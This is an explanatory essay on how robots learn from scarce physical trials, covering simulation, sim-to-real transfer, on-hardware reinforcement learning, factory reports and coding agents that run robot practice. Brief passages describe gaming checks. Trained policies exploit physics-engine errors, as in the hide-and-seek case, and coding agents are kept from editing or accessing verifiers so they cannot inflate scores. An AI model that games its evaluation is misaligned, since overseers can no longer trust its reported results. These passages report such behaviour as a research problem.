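A learner that can't make many measurements of its own might start from other people's. Software developers do this with public code, which comes with its tests and its history of faults. Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT who went on to co-found Periodic Labs, argues that the materials literature is a poor substitute. He gives three reasons in a podcast interview, reported in Chinese in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Two groups may do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. A sentence saying that researchers synthesised a material leaves out a vast number of the choices they made. And the literature contains almost no negative results.

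The last gap, unpublished failures, is a particular problem for a method that learns by comparing successes with failures. If one recipe in 20 works and only that one is published, a model trained on the papers can't learn what distinguishes it from the other 19, or even that the odds were one in 20. Fedus has an interest in this argument, since his company's business depends on generating its own data, but unpublished failures are a familiar problem across the sciences. They also leave the learner more dependent on new experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback from experiments in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy.

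### Plenty of data, few reliable scores

A good objection to counting a trial as one bit is that it can produce far more data than that. A minute of compressed video at 5 megabits a second holds 300 million bits, and a trial may also record forces, sounds, temperatures or a spectrum. On this view, physical trials supply plenty of data, but reliable ways to turn it into a score are scarce. Fedus's laboratory at Periodic Labs offers some support. Soon after it opened, its scientists said they couldn't make sense of all the data, and the company has since trained a model to read X-ray diffraction patterns. Four of the sources in *FailBench* also recorded force or sound, which might reveal whether a plug is seated, but the test used only the images.

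Snyder and colleagues scored the same robot trials in two ways to compare how many trials each method would need to show that one policy was better than another. The trials came from the Toyota study, and compared a policy that had learned from many tasks with one that had learned from a single task. One method used only success or failure. The other gave partial credit based on yes-or-no questions about milestones, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

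On five real tasks, with up to 50 trials of each policy per task, the best pass-or-fail test used 376 trials in total and reached a decision on two tasks. With partial credit, the paper's own test used 286 trials and reached a decision on four. The pass-or-fail score discarded the extra information that the trials already contained.

The saving was 24%, which is useful but far smaller than the 100-fold or greater difference in cost between a laboratory experiment and a software attempt. Partial credit cut the number of trials by 53% in simulation, where a program could check the milestones exactly, though the tasks were different. In the real trials, a person had to answer the milestone questions every time. When other people rechecked about a quarter of the Toyota team's real trials, they disagreed with 2.31% of the success labels and 6.25% of all the answers, so the more detailed score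 was less reliable than the success label.

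## Can simulation replace physical trials?

A program can check milestones exactly in a simulator because the simulator stores the position of every object. Simulated training also shares most other properties of software trials. The policy acts on a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, so a fall breaks nothing. Thousands of copies can run at once, and each can restart from the same saved state. Gao and colleagues add that researchers can replay one starting state with different actions or different friction to see what changes the result.

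The difference in scale is large. The team behind GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, generated 780,000 simulated recordings in 11 hours, which would have taken people about 6,500 hours to demonstrate. That is about 20 a second, so the 1.58 million attempts in the earlier cost example would take less than a day. (The recordings were variations on human demonstrations, not attempts by a learning policy.)

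### From a model to a working robot

Building a simulation starts with a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Engineers give it the robot's shape, masses, joints and motors, and a description of the scene. They also have to model the delays in the sensors and motors, because otherwise the simulated robot reacts instantly.

Practitioners next choose what the policy observes, which actions it can take, how it is rewarded and how the tasks get harder. Park, Margolis and Agrawal call this environment shaping and argue in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* that it is the main bottleneck. Practitioners seldom change the learning algorithm, but they may spend weeks on the reward for one task, and little of that work carries over to the next. Simulation makes trials easier to run, but setting them up still takes expert labour.

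Training in simulation can run many copies of the robot in parallel. Isaac Gym, which runs both the physics and the learning on one GPU, is 100 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier systems that ran the physics on CPUs. Researchers have used it to train four-legged robots to walk, with training times measured in minutes. They often first train a "teacher" policy that has access to exact values for quantities such as friction and contact forces, then train a "student" policy to imitate it using only the sensors that the real robot has.

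No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary its physics from trial to trial. This is domain randomisation, and its aim is to

*maximise the average of J(π; ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)*

Here ξ (xi) is the simulator's settings, such as masses, friction and delays. Engineers draw these settings from the range p(ξ), and J is the expected reward of policy π under them.

Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a 300-gram cup. If the coefficient of friction is 0.8, each finger must press with at least 1.8 newtons. A policy trained only at that value may learn to press just hard enough, and will drop the cup if the real coefficient is 0.6. Training on coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0 teaches it to press with at least 3.7 newtons, which works throughout the range. Extending the range down to 0.1 would require 14.7 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. Gao and colleagues warn that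 overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures seen in use. Another solution is to train the policy to estimate friction from the first signs of slipping and adjust its grip.

The policy then moves to the real robot, and engineers use the results to correct the simulator. They send the same commands to both, compare the movements and adjust the simulator's settings until they match. The test movements have to produce the effect being modeled, since a grasp that never slips gives little information about sliding friction. Engineers can also train a network to make the correction. In the ASAP project, researchers recorded a humanoid robot controlled by a policy trained in simulation, then trained a network to adjust the simulated actions until the simulated movements matched the recordings. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, and the robot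 then followed agile movements more accurately.

Adjusting a simulator's settings can't add a mechanism that the simulator doesn't model. Gao and colleagues imagine a fleet of robots that stall when opening the drawers in one office, although the simulated drawer opens easily. Measurements with a force-sensing gripper reveal a soft-close damper that the model lacks, and adjusting the simulated friction would not have revealed it. They also point out that a transfer is called "zero-shot" when the policy has had no further training on the real robot, even if developers used real data to set up the simulator or choose among policies.

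### How small errors add up

A standard theorem, the simulation lemma, limits how far a policy's simulated score can be from its real one. The version in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) implies that

*|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ the sum, over the H steps of a trial, of E|V(s′_real) − V(s′_sim)|*

J_real and J_sim are the policy's expected scores in reality and in the simulator. s′_real is the state that actually follows each action, and s′_sim is the state the simulator predicts. V is the score the simulator predicts from a given state to the end of the trial, and E averages over the states the policy reaches in reality.

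Suppose a trial scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the simulator predicts the wrong next state on one step in 1,000. Each step then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the gap between the simulated and real success rates. The gap is at most 10 points over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A tighter limit is the chance of at least one wrong prediction, which is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a general bound that also rises less than proportionally with the model's error.

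If the policy can earn a point at every step of an H-step task, a wrong prediction early in the trial can affect up to H later points, so the bound on the total error grows with H². *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic bound. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bound that grows in proportion to H, which is generally the best any method can achieve. It suggests that when learned models do worse than this in practice, the cause is probably the size of the error at each step rather than how errors accumulate.

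Physics engines get the next position slightly wrong at almost every step, so their usefulness depends on how much each error changes the outcome. While an arm swings through empty space, an error of a millimetre hardly affects its chance of success. At the mouth of a tight socket, the same error might reduce that chance from 90% to 10%, which adds 0.8 to the gap between simulated and real success rates in one step. Tasks that depend on contact are therefore much harder to simulate than their length suggests.

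### Policies that exploit the simulator

The lemma averages over the states that the trained policy reaches, which may differ from the states where engineers checked the simulator. Training also steers the policy towards simulator errors that raise its score. If 1,000 policies were equally good in reality and the simulator misjudged each one at random by a typical 5 percentage points, the best simulated score would be about 16 points too high. The battery search in 2020 probably overestimated its top protocols partly for this reason. Reinforcement learning strengthens this effect because a simulator's mistakes repeat. An action that benefits from a mistake once will benefit again, and the algorithm makes that action more probable each time.

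In 2019, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported that agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek had learned to exploit the physics engine. The seekers could use ramps to climb over walls. The hiders learned to exploit the engine's contact calculations to push the ramps out of the arena, and the seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air. The researchers had not programmed either behavior. They did not intend to run these policies on a robot, but robot training uses the same kind of physics engine.

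According to *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, a common cause of such errors is that the engine makes too few passes over its contact calculations at each step, which lets objects go through each other. Open-ended rewards add to the risk. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues warn that policies can easily exploit goals such as throwing a ball as far as possible.

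One safeguard that takes little compute is to replay successful trials with smaller time steps and slightly different contact settings, and to discard any behaviour that stops working. Domain randomisation also helps, because a behaviour that depends on one exact value fails in most of the randomised copies of the simulation. It can't catch the problem when every copy lacks a real mechanism, such as the damper in the drawer.

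### Which physics is cheap enough?

Simulation works best for legged walking, because the robot's body, which its makers can measure, determines most of the motion, and the policy can correct small errors at the next step. According to Gao and colleagues, policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely run on real legged robots without further training. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* how the robot company Figure taught a humanoid to walk this way in 2025. Picking up and placing rigid objects is also fairly easy to simulate.

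Circuits are well suited to simulation because manufacturers measure their transistors thoroughly and give designers equations fitted to the measurements. Designers can then simulate new arrangements of well-known parts, though engineers still test the finished chips.

Contact between objects is harder to simulate. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, lets objects overlap slightly and pushes them apart, which keeps the calculation smooth and fast. As a result, a simulated part may slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. A method called Incremental Potential Contact prevents overlap between soft objects, but engineers still have to measure the stiffness and friction of each sponge or cloth they simulate.

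For other processes, good equations exist but take too long to solve. In turbulent flow, the computation needed to follow every eddy grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed and size. Doubling a car's speed therefore multiplies the computation by about eight. In 2000 the aerodynamicist Philippe Spalart estimated that computers would not be able to simulate a whole airliner in this detail until about 2080.

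Engineers usually calculate only the average effect of the eddies, which takes less computation but is less accurate. A team at MIT led by Mohamed Elrefaie did this for 8,000 car designs in the 2024 dataset DrivAerNet++, using about 3 million processor-hours, or 375 per design. At that rate, 1.58 million trials would keep 10,000 processors busy for nearly seven years. If each run used 100 processors, it would take almost four hours, and the 650 rounds of R1-Zero's training would take about 102 days even if all the runs in each round happened at the same time. Simulations like this avoid damage and resets, but they still require a lot of computation.

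Crashes and fractures are slow to simulate because the usual method must advance in time steps shorter than sound takes to cross the smallest element of the model. For 5-millimetre steel elements, that is about a millionth of a second, so a crash lasting a tenth of a second needs 100,000 steps, each covering millions of elements. A full-car simulation typically takes a computing cluster many hours. Following a crack requires much smaller elements, and halving their size in all three dimensions multiplies the work by 16, because there are eight times as many elements and twice as many steps. The crack's path may also depend on tiny flaws that nobody has measured.

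Chemical synthesis is the extreme case. Atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation of their motion has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating one hour in a furnace would take 3.6 billion billion steps, or about 114,000 years at a million steps a second. Chemists instead calculate quantities such as the energy of a finished material, which help predict whether the material would be stable, but not whether a particular recipe will make it.

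Neural networks trained on a solver's results can run faster than the solver. MeshGraphNets, which simulates fluids, cloth and deformable solids, runs 10 to 100 times as fast as the solvers that produced its training data. But it is reliable mainly for cases like those in its training data, and its errors build up over long simulations.

### Testing at rising fidelity

Engineers often combine these tools, using fast, rough ones to eliminate most candidates and slow, accurate ones to test the rest. Suppose a car company has 100,000 possible body shapes. Simulating all of them at 375 processor-hours each would take 37.5 million processor-hours. If a fast network scores them all and the company simulates only the best 200, the simulations take 75,000 processor-hours, and the company can then test the best five shapes in a wind tunnel. Later tests can't recover a good shape that the network wrongly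 rejected, but simulating a few randomly chosen rejects would show how often this happens.

Gao and colleagues recommend that robot developers move a new policy from offline checks to a restricted space, then to slow operation without a load, and finally to normal use. Using a simulator for the offline checks works only if it ranks policies in roughly the same order as real trials would. Gao and colleagues report that SIMPLER, a simulated copy of several real robot set-ups, predicts real results far better than a measure of how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations.

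A method called SureSim combines simulated and real trials in one estimate:

*estimated real success = average of all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials*

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. It is then tested in 50 further trials, each run once in simulation and once on the robot from matching starting positions, and succeeds in 78% of the simulated runs and 66% of the real ones. Subtracting this 12-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 68%. SureSim achieved the same precision with 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on hardware alone. This saving is small, so simulation has so far reduced the trials needed for training much more than those needed for testing.

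### From a Rubik's cube to simulators built by agents

The best-known early success was OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. OpenAI estimated the simulated practice at about 13,000 years. Training began with narrow ranges for the simulator's physical settings, then made the task harder by widening each range whenever the policy did well enough. In ten trials per difficulty level, the hand solved cubes needing 15 face turns six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, twice. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and sensors in the cube reported its state. The result showed that a policy trained only in simulation could control a complicated hand, though not reliably.

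Recent results for robot arms are better, especially when success depends mainly on geometry. A model pretrained only on the 630,000 simulated recordings in the InternData-A1 collection matched π0, a leading robot model whose pretraining relied largely on real data. Varied simulations can also work better than an exact copy. In a 2025 experiment, policies trained on many loose variations of a real scene succeeded 90% of the time in that scene, against 25% for policies trained on one faithful copy. But in a 2025 study of pushing objects across a table, simulated data raised success rates two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, and the gains levelled off unless the researchers added more real data. Making the simulated physics more accurate helped more than making the images more realistic.

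Hardware can also absorb some of the error. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, reports a test with the table raised by 6 millimetres. A policy trained with a simulated rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of trials with a real rigid gripper and in 63.3% with a springy one. The springy gripper also reduced safety stops from 53.3% of trials to 16.7%.

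In 2026, coding agents began to do much of the work of building simulators. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an *IEEE Spectrum* article about agents that set up simulations and write reward functions without human demonstrations. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026), in *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal bar with a sponge. The team gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of the real task and access to a simulator. In under an hour, Astra built a simulation that reproduced the task, including the way the sponge deformed. Agents then wrote a control program and improved it in simulation, and the program worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot misjudged the bar's weight and knocked it over. The team gave the agents a video of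 the failure, which the agents used to correct both the simulation and the program.

*CaP-X* (2026) describes a training loop in which GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, changed the weights of a small language model that writes robot programs. After 50 rounds of simulated practice per task, the model was tested on a real arm, where it lifted a cube in 84% of attempts and stacked cubes in 76%. The robot's tools for seeing and moving were the same in simulation and reality, so the model had to learn only how to combine them.

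Broader tests are less encouraging. In *Agentic RSR* (Gao et al., 2026), an agent turned videos of robot workspaces into simulations and developed policies there for 18 tasks. Ten policies succeeded in simulation, and eight of those also worked on real robots. With so few tasks, the true rate of transfer from simulation to real robots could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%, and nearly half the tasks failed before reaching that stage. On Video2World, a test of rebuilding scenes from video, the best agent system's reconstructions supported the task 25.5% of the time, against 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. GPT-6 Astra scored only 10.7%, although it recovered the objects' shapes more accurately than any other system. A reconstruction with accurate shapes can still be unusable, for example if a cabinet's hinge is in the wrong place.

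Agents also allow simulation on a larger scale. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) offers 10,807 automatically built environments and prevents the coding agents that train in them from accessing the verifier. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) uses agents to build 200 environments, including some with liquids and cloth, and reports that training raised the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 0% to 53%. It attributes the slow progress so far to unrealistic simulators rather than to simulation itself.

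Building simulated environments still takes time and computing power. One agent system can spend several hours on a single room, according to MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data*. Writing rewards by hand also takes a lot of work, and the results often don't match what the designer wanted, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. They add that earlier systems that use language models to write rewards typically rely on coarse signals such as the success rate.

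### Simulators learned from video

Another way to avoid building a simulator by hand is to train one. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after a given action, often as video. It can learn about materials that are hard to describe in equations. But the recordings it trains on mostly show successful work, so it tends to predict success.

O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, summarises WorldOracle, a test of seven leading models. In one case a real arm missed a piece of fruit, but the model's video showed the gripper lifting it. A policy trained in a simulation that makes this error would be rewarded for missed grasps and would not learn to avoid them. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for predicting the position of the arm but 45.4 for the object it was handling. Its score for matching the real video fell from 54 over the first 30 seconds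 to 27 over complete sequences, while GE-Sim 2.0's fell only from 74 to 63.

Large world models also take a lot of computation to run. Paxton (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, introduces a method that uses a large model to generate the trials and a small one to calculate how to improve the policy. Real data can also correct a world model. The VLAW method alternates between improving the world model with real trials and training the policy inside it. It raised the success rate on a real robot by 39 percentage points over the starting policy, and did better than training the policy directly on the successful real trials.

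### Vedder's case for simulators

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will learn the way language models did, first by imitating large collections of recordings and then by reinforcement learning. He argues that imitation made language models confidently wrong because it rewarded plausible guesses, and that reinforcement learning largely fixed this by scoring whole attempts. Robot models have similar problems with reliability, and people can't correct them by hand for every new task. He is highly confident that the solution will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which developers build a conventional physics simulation of a real scene rather than a learned world model, train the robot model there, and then move it back to the real robot.

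The arithmetic of physical trials and the results in legged walking both support Vedder. His comparison with language models is weaker, because a coding agent's sandbox runs the same kind of software that the agent will work on later, whereas a simulated drawer only approximates a real one. Paxton writes that reinforcement learning has yet to deliver strong results for robots that handle objects, because those tasks are hard to simulate accurately. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, adds that building a simulation that includes whatever determines success takes a lot of work. Coding agents are quickly reducing that work, which is the best reason to expect Vedder to be right about more tasks than the current results cover.

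O'Shei replies that agent-built simulation replaces a shortage of data with a problem of evaluation and transfer, because the policy adapts to the engine's assumptions and not to the friction and sensor noise of a real machine. Hardware remains the final test. Vedder's plan also ends on the real robot, so it is compatible with this view, but the need for hardware testing limits how much the plan can save. The roughly 3,000 trials needed to show 99.9% reliability still have to run on real machines, however long the policy was trained in simulation. If a part takes months to wear out, the engineers may have no real results to check the simulator against.

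## What have robots learned by practising on real hardware?

A policy that trains on the robot itself has no reality gap, because it practises with the same friction, wear and sensor noise it will meet in use. This kind of training used to take too many trials to be practical for most tasks, and Google's grasping farms took months to teach a single skill. Since 2024, several teams have taught robots precise skills with hours or days of practice, most using versions of the same method.

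### A recipe for learning in hours

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined the parts into a system called HIL-SERL at the University of California, Berkeley. It learns one task at a time from camera images, in four steps:

1. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. The team trains a small neural network to tell them apart, which it usually does with more than 95% accuracy. This network becomes the verifier, giving a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.
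2. The operator records 20 to 30 successful demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. An off-policy algorithm draws half of each training batch from human data and half from practice.
4. The operator watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. These corrections join the human data, and the operator steps in less often as the policy improves.

The demonstrations solve the problem of rare success by giving the algorithm rewarded examples from the start. The corrections show the policy how to recover from its own mistakes, which flawless demonstrations don't cover. The corrections have to be short, because if the operator repeatedly guides the robot all the way to success, the algorithm overestimates how well the policy would do alone, and training can become unstable.

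The table shows some of the results, each from 100 test trials. The hours include pauses and scripted movements as well as the attempts.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
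| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |

On most tasks, the imitation policies had as many practice trials as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. HIL-SERL also finished faster, averaging 5.4 seconds against 9.6 for the imitation policies, because its discount factor makes an early reward worth more than a late one. Imitation training doesn't reward finishing faster than the operator.

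Without human demonstrations or corrections, the policy had a 0% success rate on all three tasks in this comparison. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, its success rate was 100% at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at fitting the dashboard panel.

A perfect record in 100 trials shows only that the success rate is probably above 97%. Each policy did a single task from a limited range of starting positions, often with the part already in the gripper. HIL-SERL is still strong evidence that a few hours of practice can be enough to learn a narrow skill.

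### Practice for large robot models

Robot developers now often start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence, which makes the π series of VLAs, has improved them through practice in two ways.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, retrain the whole model with a method called RECAP. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps. RECAP then scores each stretch of movement:

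*advantage = predicted steps remaining before − predicted steps remaining after − steps taken*

Suppose the network predicts that a robot needs 300 more steps to fold a shirt. After 50 steps, it predicts that 220 remain. The advantage is 300 − 220 − 50 = 30, so the movement saved 30 steps compared with the first prediction.

The trainer marks each movement as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, except that all human corrections are marked positive. The model then learns to reproduce all the movements, good and bad, with the mark as part of its input. In use, it always receives the positive mark. This method lets the model learn from failed attempts and old data, and avoids calculating the exact probability of each movement, which PPO requires and which is difficult for this kind of model.

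The amount of practice depended on the task. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections. Success passed 90% after one round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second. If every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit used in testing, one round of box assembly would take 160 robot-hours.

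Physical Intelligence reports that practice more than doubled throughput on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In another test, the company targeted a single fault, a tendency to fold a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The company's raters judged the attempts.

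Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, needed much less practice because they left the large model unchanged. They trained an add-on to compress the model's internal picture of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. A small network then used the token to adjust the movements that the large model proposed, so as to

*maximise Q(state, action) − β × (distance from the proposed movement)²*

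Q is the estimated future reward, and β sets how closely the small network must follow the proposal. The robot therefore stayed close to movements that were already reasonable as it explored. It also practised only the hardest part of each task, which usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds.

The small network chose ten commands at a time. At 50 commands a second, a ten-second insertion therefore takes 50 decisions instead of 500, so the algorithm has far fewer decisions to connect with the reward at the end. When Xu and colleagues gave HIL-SERL the same amount of data on plugging in an Ethernet cable, it failed to learn the task, which they attribute to its choosing one command at a time.

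Each task took 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations and then 400 to 1,000 practice attempts. Success at driving a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. Success at the Ethernet task was already high, but the robot became faster. Based on the median number of commands per insertion in Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), an insertion took 4.6 seconds before practice and 1.3 seconds after. Human operators took 2.9 seconds. The robot had learned to press the connector and wiggle it into place, which nobody had demonstrated.

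Training on the Ethernet task took two hours, but the robot practised the insertion for only 15 minutes of that. Resets and other overhead took up the rest, so a faster robot would hardly have shortened the session. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier, two hours of supervision and 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations cost between $120 and $480 in labour. This is cheap for a skill that a factory uses thousands of times a day, but the cost recurs for every new skill.

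Other teams have tested which parts of the training method matter. *IG-RFT* (2026) trains its value estimates on recorded data before people start correcting the robot, and reports that skipping this stage lowered success by 21.2 percentage points, to 63.8%. Retraining a whole model may also be unnecessary, since *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) found that retraining just one block of its network can work about as well.

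### Reports from factories

Some companies now say they use this kind of learning in production. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the Chinese company AgiBot tested its system on a pilot line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. AgiBot says its robots learned new skills in tens of minutes and completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation. The training time is plausible because AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, was the lead researcher on HIL-SERL. But the article doesn't give the number of trials or a comparison with another method, so the 100% figure is hard to interpret.

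Eight AgiBot robots later loaded and unloaded parts around the clock on a Longcheer tablet line from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This is stronger evidence of the robots' endurance than of how they learned. AgiBot says in a statement carried by the news agency AAP that bringing its G2 robot into Longcheer's mass production took four months. If training takes tens of minutes, it is a tiny part of that time.

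*KinetIQ Ascend*, from the London company Humanoid, describes three tasks that a two-armed robot practised, in each case starting from a policy trained on demonstrations.

| Task | Practice | Success before | Success after | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings an hour |
| Handing a bottle to a person | 3 days | 80% | 98% | up 85% |
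| Lifting a tote (a storage box) with both arms | 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% | 122 to 279 totes an hour |

Unlike the other teams, Humanoid used the on-policy method PPO, which helps explain why its runs lasted days. Each tote attempt took 23 seconds before training and 13 after, so there could have been time for roughly 15,000 to 27,000 attempts in four days, compared with at most 1,000 for the RL token method. PPO was practical partly because the starting policies already succeeded fairly often. Humanoid also trained a value network to work out which movements contributed to success, and found methods without one very inefficient.

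The company made the robot carry out its commands faster, first by 25% and then by 50%. In one run, the robot fumbled after each increase. Its average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 after the first, then recovered with practice before the next. When the team ran the original policy directly at the highest speed, it performed too badly to recover through learning.

Humanoid also measured how much the environment changed during training by running the original policy instead of the new one in about 10% of attempts. In one run, the average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose by just as much. The company therefore compares its gains with the original policy's results over the same period.

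Humanoid's target is 99.9% success. The company, which sells these robots, argues that more training time on the robots will be enough to reach it, because the real training curve has so far followed a simulated one that reached 100%. But the simulated run can't show failures that the simulator doesn't model, and the tote policy still has to cut its failures by a factor of 11 to reach the target.

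### Coding agents that run the practice

In most of this work, people reset the scene, judged the results or decided what to try next. In *ENPIRE* (June 2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley gave many of these jobs to coding agents. They tested three agents with then-recent models: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot's Kimi Code with K2.6.

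People guide the set-up stage, in which an agent writes the software that makes a task repeatable:

- **Safety limits.** The software restricts where and how the arms can move. Breaking a limit ends the trial and triggers a reset. The gripper also has a maximum force, so a misaligned part makes the robot stall instead of breaking something.
- **Reward.** A person supplies a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the verifier must be. For threading a zip tie, the agent wrote a program that finds the strap and the head in two camera views and checks whether one passes through the other. It made the program fast enough to return a verdict in under 150 milliseconds.
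- **Reset.** The agent combines existing tools for recognising objects, planning movements and gripping. To reset a graphics card, the robot finds the card and its slot, pulls the card out and moves it to a starting position.

For inserting pins into a box, the verifier combines the camera images with the gripper's height and an estimate of the force, which gives it direct information about contact that the general-purpose camera judges lacked. Resets return the robot to the start of the hardest part of the task, as in the RL token work. Once people approve the software, the agents can use it but not change it, so they can't raise their scores by editing the verifier.

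In the second stage, the agents work without people. They read research papers, rewrite the training code, run trials on the robot and study the recordings. They can write control rules by hand, train a neural network on demonstrations or use reinforcement learning. ENPIRE is an experiment loop with training loops inside it. Trial results can change the robot policy's weights, but the language models that direct the work stay the same.

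The team gave the agents a working reinforcement learning system for real robots, built on earlier research by some of the same people. On pin insertion, the agents tried dozens of ideas in a few hours. According to NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, the project's website, the most effective change to the training method was a penalty for straying too far from demonstrated behaviour, which raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. The penalty is much like the one in the RL token work. Mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning added 3.8 points, and most other gains were about a point or less.

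One entry on the website's timeline, labelled only "Re-evaluate", shows a gain of 12.5 points. If the agents only retested an existing policy, measurement noise raised the score more than any of their training improvements did.

### From simulated blocks to real ones

The team also tested the agents on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The agents wrote control rules for this task instead of training a neural network. All three solved it in simulation, where Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot.

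Xiao and colleagues blame the variability of the real world. Friction, the robot's movements and the block's response differ between trials and between machines, so a rule that worked once may fail the next time. An agent in a simulator can change one line of code and see exactly what effect it had, but on a real robot it needs repeated trials to separate that effect from chance.

Codex succeeded on an easier version of Push-T without camera images, taking 72 minutes with other recorded data, compared with about 55 minutes when it could look at images directly. When it had to ask a separate model to describe the images, it took 99 minutes because the repeated requests slowed it down.

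### What 99% means

ENPIRE's main result is a 99% success rate on tasks that include Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. This counts a trial as successful if the robot finishes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, the chance of success would be

*1 − (1 − p)⁸*

where p is the chance of success on one try. This equals 99% when p is only about 44%. The tries are not independent, because the robot sees how the last one failed and can adjust, so the real figure for a single try could be higher or lower.

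The team argues that recovery is part of reliability. That is reasonable for a loose pin that the robot can pick up again, but less so where a failed try damages the part or a production line allows time for only one try. The number is also not comparable with HIL-SERL's 100% or Humanoid's 98.9%, and it does not show that the policy meets an industrial target of 99.9% at normal speed.

### Eight robots, two and a half times the speed

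Because the agents can run practice without an attendant, adding robots should make learning faster. ENPIRE tested this with fleets of one, four and eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and its own coding agent. The agents tried different ideas in parallel and shared code through Git, a version-control system, so they could copy one another's successes.

| Task | One station | Eight stations | Speed-up |
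|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 2.5 times |
| Pin insertion | more than 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | at least 2.25 times |

Total robot time roughly tripled, from 5 to 16 station-hours on Push-T. A standard formula called Amdahl's law gives a sense of the limit. If a share s of the work can't run in parallel, then n stations give a speed-up of

*1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)*

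A speed-up of 2.5 with eight stations implies that s is about 31%. On that assumption, even an unlimited number of stations would make the work only about 3.2 times as fast.

The robots often stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code, fixed bugs or waited for the language model to respond. The idle share grew with the fleet, because each agent spent more time summarising what the others had done. Token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. The total tokens needed to reach success rose much more steeply than the time needed fell. Some work also has to happen in order, because an agent can't build on a good idea until another agent has found it.

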